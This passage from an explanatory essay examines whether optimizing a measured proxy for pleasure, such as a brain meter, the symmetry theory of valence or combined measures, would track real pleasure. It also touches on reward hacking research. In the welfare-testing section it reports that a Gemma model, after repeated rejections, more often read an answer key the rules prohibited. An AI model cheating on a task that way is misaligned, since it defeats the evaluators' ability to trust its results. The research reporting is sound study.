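Neth's discussion of hollow structures drew on a theorem from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which gives exact conditions under which a proxy that ignores part of the goal must eventually do harm. In the paper's model, the goal increases with each of several features, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The first condition is that, for any level of the goal, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and at least one ignored feature can fall low enough, maximizing any proxy that omits a feature eventually pushes the goal below any given level.

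This usually happens because of diminishing returns. The first units of a measured feature may be worth more than the ignored features they displace, but later units are worth less, and the optimizer keeps adding them anyway.

A sum of features may understate how fragile pleasure is, because some features may be indispensable. Suppose pleasure needs four features, each of which takes energy: activity in the circuit that the meter reads, a subject, integration and duration. Suppose also that pleasure equals the product of their shares of the energy, and that the three unmeasured features split equally the energy that the circuit doesn't use.

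| Energy going to the measured circuit | Pleasure as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0 |

An optimizer that starts at 10 percent increases pleasure at first, then destroys nearly all of it while the reading keeps rising. The real relation between these features is unknown, but multiplying them captures the idea that no amount of circuit activity produces pleasure if there is no one to enjoy it.

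A subject is whoever the experience feels good to. As with the happiness formula, we can't learn from data from people what a subject requires or how much energy that takes. If a subject requires memory or a sense of its own body, an optimizer that removes these to give the reward circuit more energy also removes the subject.

Integration is the joining of activity in different places into one experience. A meter that adds up measurements from several regions gives the same reading whether or not the regions communicate. Connections use space and energy, so an optimizer would tend to cut them. This does no harm if small, separate circuits can each feel pleasure, but the rat experiments give some reason to doubt that they can, because one hedonic hotspot needed another to increase "liking".

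A builder can easily forget to measure duration. If the meter records only peak activity, a millisecond burst counts as much as an hour of joy, even though the burst may be too short for anyone to feel. Averaging over time fixes this for brains like ours, but a digital mind might run a thousand times faster or slower, so the builder would have to decide whether to count clock time or time as the mind experiences it.

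One of the two solutions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is to have the optimizer keep every ignored feature at its starting value. The builder can then choose a proxy for which any gain is also a gain in the goal. For pleasure, this would mean starting with a living person and changing nothing except the measured activity. That is hard to guarantee when nobody has a full list of the features, and it rules out the resource savings that make hedonium attractive.

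The builder could instead revise the proxy often, each time including the features that would contribute most to the goal per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement over small changes to the world, if the optimizer wastes no resources and works slowly enough for the revisions to keep up. But the builder has to know which features matter most for pleasure in minds that have already changed.

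The formula of Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much retraining the proxy could help. Retraining it at $k$ equally spaced points would raise the reinforcement learning gain at distance $d$ by $\beta d \ln k$, if each new proxy were as good as the first. Going from one proxy to two would add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time. Retraining wouldn't reduce the regressional loss in $\alpha$.

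### How the failures combine

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both extremal and causal failure. Longer answers may be better up to a point, after which more length adds nothing. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A language model that pads its answers can run into both problems, and we can't tell from the falling score how much each contributes.

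Something similar could happen to a builder who keeps strengthening the search. While the builder is choosing among ordinary minds, most of the loss comes from measurement error. Breeding from the winners then produces minds unlike any in the validation study. Some will have new connections or unusually large circuits, which provide new ways to raise the reading without raising pleasure. Extremal failure can therefore create a causal shortcut. For example, a drug that increased both "wanting" and "liking" in ordinary brains might increase only "wanting" in a brain with much larger "wanting" circuits.

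If the builder pays for readings, the higher readings also raise the payments, which can make designing a fake worthwhile. Contractors may not have to find the meter's weak spots themselves, since the builder's search has already found some and contractors can see them in what the builder buys.

One failure can also limit another. If a meter stops rising at a certain level of activity, neither an optimizer nor a contractor gains anything by using a shortcut to push activity past that level.

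### When stronger optimization is not worse

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the best theoretical case that strong optimization will end badly. The agent in its model understands its environment completely and maximizes a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. The model assumes that optimizing an arbitrary objective would leave almost nothing of value, and that an outcome's value is unrelated to the value of other outcomes or to whether the agent can bring it about. Under these assumptions, the agent does worse than one acting at random unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the goal. The proxy has to identify a great many good outcomes, because the agent may be unable to achieve any particular one.

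Optimizing an arbitrary objective would plausibly leave almost no pleasure, because most arrangements of matter presumably feel nothing. The assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated is less plausible, since a mind very similar to a happy one is probably happy. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with equal value, and argue that the information required would probably still be enormous.

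But the same work also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on the information a proxy can contain, however low, some proxy within that limit does better than not optimizing at all, provided the optimization is weak enough and some of the choices open to an uninformed agent are better than others. This means that a result about extreme optimization is not an argument against moderate optimization, though it doesn't guarantee that the builder's own proxy is one that helps.

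In some cases, stronger optimization does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is wrong by the same amount, the ranking is still perfect, and choosing from more candidates can't lower the expected value of the goal. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the candidates that optimization favours. In most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never fell, even under the strongest optimization they tried.

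A builder can sometimes change the search so that more of it helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, and performance on the mathematics problems kept improving as the number of candidates grew. In the robot experiments, a gentler form of selection, which picks high-scoring actions more often instead of always taking the highest, helped only modestly. A penalty on unfamiliar minds would protect the builder similarly, but it would also lower the scores of the strange designs that hedonium might require.

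Even a fall in pleasure doesn't prove that further optimization will make things worse. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall. They state a theorem that for best-of-$n$ selection and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between proxy and goal. The theorem holds if average pleasure changes direction at most once as readings rise, but it doesn't hold for every relation. Suppose minds in the lower half of the readings feel nothing, as do those between the top 0.1 percent and the top millionth, and all the others have one unit of pleasure. A mind chosen at random has 0.5 units on average. The best of 10 has 0.99, the best of 30,000 has 0.03, and the best of 100 million has almost exactly 1, so the curve changes direction twice. A builder who doesn't know whether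 the theorem's condition is met can't tell from one fall whether pleasure will rise again.

A builder can also increase the total reading by copying a mind whose pleasure people have already checked. If the copies are exact and their surroundings are equally good, a thousand copies have a thousand times the pleasure, and none is more extreme than the original. However, the larger project would still attract contractors trying to sell fakes.

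## Whether a better theory or more measures would close the gap

All four failures require the proxy and pleasure to be different things. If someone discovered a property identical to pleasure, the builder could maximize pleasure by maximizing that property. $M$ would equal $G$ in every state, so there would be no error to select for and no way to raise one without the other. Similarly, the temperature of a simple gas is a measure of the average energy of its molecules' motion, so raising that energy always raises the temperature, even at extreme values.

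The symmetry theory of valence claims to have found such a property.

### What the symmetry theory identifies with pleasure

*Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2017) starts from three assumptions. The first is that every conscious experience has a corresponding mathematical object with exactly the same structure. The second is that this structure is rich, perhaps including a geometry. The third is that some experiences really do feel better than others, by an amount that one could in principle measure. If all three are true, the object must somehow encode how pleasant the experience is.

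To guess which mathematical property corresponds to pleasantness, Johnson looks for one that resembles it. Pleasantness seems to belong to an experience as a whole, to be simple, to have no other feelings as its parts, and to matter a great deal. Symmetry is similar in these respects. Music is another hint, since a little dissonance can abruptly spoil a pleasant piece, and two favourite songs played at once sound worse than either alone. Johnson concludes that the pleasantness of an experience corresponds to the symmetry of the mathematical object representing it, but grants that these considerations narrow the search and aren't a deduction.

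A symmetry is a transformation that leaves an object unchanged. A square has eight, made up of four rotations (including not turning it at all) and four reflections, and a non-square rectangle has four. The complete set is the object's symmetry group, and Johnson prefers to measure symmetry by the group's size. In his theory, unpleasant experiences have "antisymmetry", like the sound of nails on a chalkboard, and neutral ones merely lack symmetry, like white noise.

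The Qualia Research Institute's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the theory as a law of nature that holds exactly for every conscious system. If that is correct, the theory would apply even to hedonium.

### Where the gap returns

The builder can't put a mathematical object on a meter. Someone has to construct it from physical measurements, and the Qualia Research Institute describes what this would take. Let $D$ be the data from a brain and $\mathcal{C}$ the correct rule for turning the data into the object that represents the experience. Nobody knows $\mathcal{C}$, so the builder has to use a guess, $\hat{\mathcal{C}}$. If the theory is true and we measure pleasure on the same scale as symmetry, then

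$$G = \mathrm{sym}(\mathcal{C}(D)), \qquad M = \mathrm{sym}(\hat{\mathcal{C}}(D)).$$

Even assuming that symmetry is pleasure, $M$ is only a guess at the symmetry. As with any other error in a proxy, a search for high values of $M$ will tend to find data on which the guess is wrong.

The guess matters because two objects can carry the same information and have different symmetries. If we stretch a drawing of a square by 10 percent in one direction, we get a rectangle. The stretch loses no information, since it can be reversed, but it reduces the symmetry group from eight members to four. The Qualia Research Institute recognizes that the theory would be ill-defined if any encoding were as good as another. It says the choice may become obvious once we know which physical processes constitute consciousness and where one mind ends and another begins. Until then, it suggests favouring the encodings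 that transform the data least. It also thinks plausible encodings are unlikely to differ dramatically in symmetry, but the stretched square suggests that the size of the group could be quite sensitive to the choice.

A small change can also greatly reduce the size of the group. If we move one corner of a square slightly, at most two of its eight symmetries survive. The Qualia Research Institute's *PrincipiaQualia* quotes Johnson's 2023 statement that an exact calculation may be intractable for the foreseeable future, partly because a single point out of position can break a symmetry. Pleasure doesn't seem to collapse when one neuron fires late, so a usable measure would have to count approximate symmetries, and someone would have to decide how approximate they may be.

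### Consonance among patterns of brain activity

*Quantifying Bliss* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) proposes a way to estimate the symmetry from brain scans using the connectome, the map of the brain's long-range wiring. The wiring has natural patterns of activity, called connectome harmonics, much as a guitar string has a fundamental tone and overtones. Some vary smoothly across the whole brain, and others alternate between small areas. *N,N-dimethyltryptamine effects on connectome harmonics, subjective experience and comparative psychedelic experiences* compares the method to a Fourier transform, which breaks a sound into its frequencies.

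The researcher works out how much of each harmonic is present, treats whatever they can't explain as noise, and then goes through the harmonics in pairs. Two notes a semitone apart sound rough because their frequencies are close enough to interfere, and Gómez-Emilsson supposes that two brain harmonics clash in the same way. Adding up the clashes gives the dissonance. Subtracting this from all the interactions that could have occurred gives the consonance, which should track pleasure.

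In a simple version, let $p_i$ be the power of harmonic $i$, and let $d_{ij}$ run from 0 for a pair that doesn't clash to 1 for a pair that clashes completely. Then

$$\text{consonance} = \sum_{i<j} \min(p_i, p_j)\,(1 - d_{ij}).$$

An optimizer would exploit this formula by filling the brain with as many strong, well-separated waves as it could, whether or not their frequencies formed anything like a chord. Two harmonics that split one unit of power equally and don't clash score 0.5, while ten that split the same unit score 4.5. Doubling all the power doubles the score. A brain with all its power in a single harmonic would score zero because it has no pairs, although it would arguably be more orderly than the others. A better formula could fix these particular faults, but the builder would need some way to tell that it was right.

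We also know why two close tones sound rough. They stimulate overlapping parts of the inner ear, and brain harmonics need not have any equivalent. The harmonics also vary with consciousness, not just mood. *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness* reports that, among patients with disorders of consciousness, the pattern that distinguished those without signs of hidden awareness from those with such signs closely resembled the pattern under moderate anaesthesia, with a correlation of 0.94. A builder who pushed the harmonics towards consonance might therefore change how conscious the brain is as well as how it feels.

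### Objections to the theory itself

Critics have complained that "symmetry" has no clear meaning here. One pointed out that reflecting a brain from front to back does not leave it unchanged, and that nobody can name a transformation that leaves an experience unchanged either. Johnson replied that the theory is about the representation of the experience, not the brain. He conceded that it depends on a formal account of consciousness that doesn't exist yet, but expects the right measure of symmetry to be obvious once it does. His position is coherent, but until that account exists, the builder would be maximizing a guess at the right measure.

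The same critic gave the example of a toe that hurts so much that its owner can think of nothing else. Johnson proposes testing the theory by checking whether more pleasant brain states are more compressible, meaning that they can be described more briefly, other things being equal. But an all-consuming pain also seems to contain very little information. Gómez-Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly symmetrical, with a few imperfections that cause profound dissonance. If so, compressibility can't distinguish bliss from agony. The best and worst possible experiences would also differ only slightly in symmetry, so a builder who aimed for perfect symmetry and just missed might create extreme suffering.

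Seizures are an obvious test case because huge numbers of neurons fire together in them. Some seizures are blissful and others are terrifying, and critics attribute the difference to where in the brain they occur. Gómez-Emilsson answers that synchrony alone isn't enough. Half of a brain could be synchronized at one frequency and the other half at a slightly different one, which would produce high average synchrony and perhaps the greatest possible dissonance. He says most seizures also lack overtones, unlike the seizure-like activity that one study recorded during the jhanas, which are states of deep, often blissful meditative absorption. That activity had a clean signal at 5.6 cycles per second and another at 11.23, about an octave higher.

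This distinction is reasonable, but the figures can't establish how exact the octave was. Johnson proposes stimulating the thalamus at a set of harmonious frequencies and then at a slightly mistuned set, and predicts that the first will feel much better. The mistuned frequencies are off by at most 0.07 cycles per second. The jhana signal misses a perfect octave by 0.03, but because 5.6 is rounded, the true discrepancy could be larger or zero, so the meditators' octave could be in tune or out of tune by the standard of Johnson's test.

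When a neuroscientist asked in 2021 for evidence that dissonance in the brain goes with suffering, Johnson answered that early results from meditators and people on MDMA looked promising but that the institute had no peer-reviewed work on it yet. Gómez-Emilsson writes that finding consonant harmonics in very pleasant states would validate the theory, but that not finding them would not invalidate it, because symmetry could show up in other ways. This can't be quite right, because a result can support a theory only if its absence would count against the theory. Suppose we give the theory a 10 percent chance of being true, and the predicted result has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. Finding the result should then raise our estimate to 23 percent, and not finding it should lower our estimate to 3 percent.

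Even if the stimulation experiment succeeded, it would not show whether symmetry is pleasure or only causes it. A commenter on Johnson's extract suggests that consonance may merely trigger pleasure in brains like ours. If so, a device with perfect internal harmony might feel no pleasure, because it could lack whatever consonance acts on in our brains.

Another gap would remain even if pleasure were identical to symmetry and the builder could measure symmetry perfectly. Integrated information theory, one of the main inspirations for Johnson's work, proposes a number called $\Phi$ for how conscious a system is. Johnson observed that $\Phi$ drops very rapidly as symmetry increases, because a fully symmetrical system has no room for the complexity that $\Phi$ measures. A perfectly symmetrical state might then be perfectly pleasant but barely conscious. Johnson therefore treats a system's happiness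 as depending on both its valence and its degree of consciousness. The builder would have to maximize some combination of the two, which requires a second theory that could also be wrong.

### How a functionalist sees the matter

Functionalists think a state is a pleasure because of what it does, such as leading a creature to continue an activity and seek it again, or making its judgements more positive. On this view, anything that plays that whole role is pleasure, and there is no further fact about feeling for the builder to get wrong.

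Functionalism also makes an identity claim, and anyone can investigate causal roles from outside, which is an advantage. But a choice score or the activity in one circuit is only part of the role, so an optimizer can still raise it and leave out the rest. The builder also has to decide which parts are essential. If pleasure only has to reinforce behaviour, a very simple program could have it. If it also has to affect memory, attention and mood, hedonium would need most of a mind. Functionalists disagree about this, so the builder could still choose the wrong definition.

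Johnson rejects functionalism and thinks feeling depends on physical structure. If a digital computer simulated a delighted brain in full detail, a functionalist would normally count the simulation as delighted. Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory, holds that it would experience next to nothing. The two sides could agree on every measurement of the computer and still disagree about what it feels, so the builder can't settle the question by collecting more data of the same kind.

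### Requiring several measures to agree

A builder who doesn't trust any one theory could combine several imperfect measures. Whether this helps depends on how far their errors are independent.

Suppose each measure is pleasure plus an error, and that the error has three times the variance of pleasure, which gives the familiar correlation of 0.5. The builder averages $k$ measures. If $s$ is the variance of the error that all of them share and $u$ is the variance of the error peculiar to each one, with the variance of pleasure set to 1, the average correlates with pleasure at

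$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s + u/k}}.$$

Only the term $u/k$ shrinks as the builder adds measures. The table gives the expected pleasure of the candidate with the highest average measure out of a million, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Measures averaged | Independent errors | Two thirds of error variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
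| 10 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Two measures with independent errors are better than any number of measures that share two thirds of their error variance. Measures of pleasure seem likely to share errors, since researchers check brain measures against people's ratings. In language models, all the measures that moved with the euphoric images could have been responding to the kittens in them rather than to pleasure.

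The builder also has to decide how to combine the measures. The faulty meter gives a false reading of 10 for one candidate in 10,000. If a second meter has the same fault independently, both will fail together for only about one candidate in 100 million, so the chance of a joint failure among a million candidates is about 1 percent. Averaging the readings would waste this advantage, because a false 10 and an ordinary 0 average 5, while the highest average among genuine pairs of readings is about 3.8. The builder should instead rank candidates by the lower of their two readings, so that a false reading on one meter can't win without a high reading on the other. The second meter gives no protection if the same cause sets off both faults.

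### Why earlier agreement doesn't guarantee later agreement with pleasure

The builder could check whether errors are shared by studying ordinary minds, but that may not reveal the error that matters. Suppose two meters both read

$$M_1 = M_2 = G + B,$$

where $B$ is some feature that barely varies among ordinary minds. If the variance of $B$ is 0.01 and the variance of pleasure is 1, each meter correlates with pleasure at 0.995. No validation study would find much to complain about. An optimizer that can raise $B$ to 100 will do so, and the meters will still agree perfectly with each other.

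Disagreement between measures is therefore a useful warning, but agreement doesn't rule out a failure. A builder could improve the warning by keeping one measure out of the optimization and using it only to check the result. This works best once, because a builder who rejects each failure and tries again makes the check part of the search. If every design tried lacks pleasure but has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes reaches 51 percent after 14 attempts.

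### Three tests of functional welfare

For language models, Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests of whether measures detect a real state. They define functional welfare as the welfare-like dispositions and behaviours that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. Their tests answer an objection from Xiao and colleagues, who argue that AI welfare metrics have no external validation. If a developer overrates a model's ability to write code, the code eventually fails, but no comparable failure exposes a bad welfare metric. Training the model can also change the metric's reading.

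Jhaveri and colleagues first test whether different indicators move together, and then whether the state predicts behaviour in settings unlike the one that produced it. The third test is for models trained to be in a better state, and checks whether the training changed more than their tone. A model's calm writing becomes part of its later input, which could make it seem calmer still, so they give the trained model and the original the same conversation history and compare what each does next.

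They tried the tests on Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting its answers. On ordinary requests, four rejections raised the frustration in its final reply from 0.3 to 4.6 out of 10, as judged by another model. The other indicators also moved towards distress, but they peaked in different situations. Self-reported negative feeling was highest when a hostile partner kept changing its demands, whereas an internal measure of desperation was highest when a user was in crisis. The self-reports also stayed high after a neutral message had brought the judged frustration back down. The team counted this as a partial pass and suspects that there is a family of related states rather than a single one.

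The second test also gave a partial pass. After seven rejections, Gemma misbehaved in 65 percent of the new scenarios, compared with 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from Gemma reading an answer key, which the rules prohibited. Internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted the misbehaviour, with each standard deviation increase associated with about 30 percent higher odds. But rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic, and steering it towards desperation changed its behaviour no more than steering it in a random direction.

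The trained models passed the third test. One version, trained on its own correct solutions and on episodes of finding and fixing mistakes, misbehaved 48 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the original model on the same histories. It also misbehaved less after neutral histories, so most of the improvement was not specific to rejection. Two other kinds of training reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused but made the model worse at correcting errors.

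These tests would be useful to a functionalist builder, especially the second, because it looks for effects that nobody has trained into the measure. However, Jhaveri and colleagues can answer Xiao's objection only because they define functional welfare as whatever dispositions make it useful for explaining behaviour. If training changes all of those dispositions together, they say, it has changed the functional welfare. That reply works for felt pleasure only if functionalism is true. They also recommend keeping functional welfare within a benign range rather than maximizing it, because they expect very high levels to bring problems such as sycophancy.

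### The missing check

With most proxies, someone can eventually check the goal directly. A school can find out whether pupils with high test scores can do the work later, and a charity can count how many children survived. These checks may be slow and expensive, but they don't depend on the proxy.

Every check on pleasure uses a report, a behaviour or a theory. We trust reports partly because they fit people's behaviour, we trust behaviour partly because people who behave that way report enjoyment, and we test theories against both. Each of us can compare a report with the feeling itself only in our own case, and only if we remember or attend to the feeling correctly. Shrinkage doesn't remove this problem, because it depends on the same unknown correlation between the proxy and pleasure.

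Someone who entered an optimized state and came back could offer a partial check. Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) did something similar in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, using fMRI and EEG to record an experienced meditator's brain as he entered the jhanas. He reported extreme joy, and activity changed promptly in 11 regions that the team had linked to features of such reports. The study had one subject, who knew what jhanas should feel like, so it is weak evidence about any particular brain measure. But it shows that a person can enter a very unusual state, come back and describe it.

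A builder could strengthen the check by having each volunteer compare two of their own states without knowing which has the higher reading. If the states felt equally good, the chance of nine or more out of ten volunteers preferring the one with the higher reading would be only about 1 percent. This would also avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently.

The volunteers could still be wrong. In the jhanas, awareness of the outside world dims and inner speech fades, so it is hard to report anything at the time, and later reports depend on memory. A state could also leave people rating it as better than it felt, or craving to return to it. Asking again weeks later would reduce the craving's influence, but the volunteers would remember the state less accurately.

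This check can't cover hedonium that has no memory or language. Perhaps a volunteer could one day connect their brain to such a device and describe what it added to their experience. But the volunteer would be describing what a human brain feels with the device attached, and the device might feel something quite different, or nothing, on its own.
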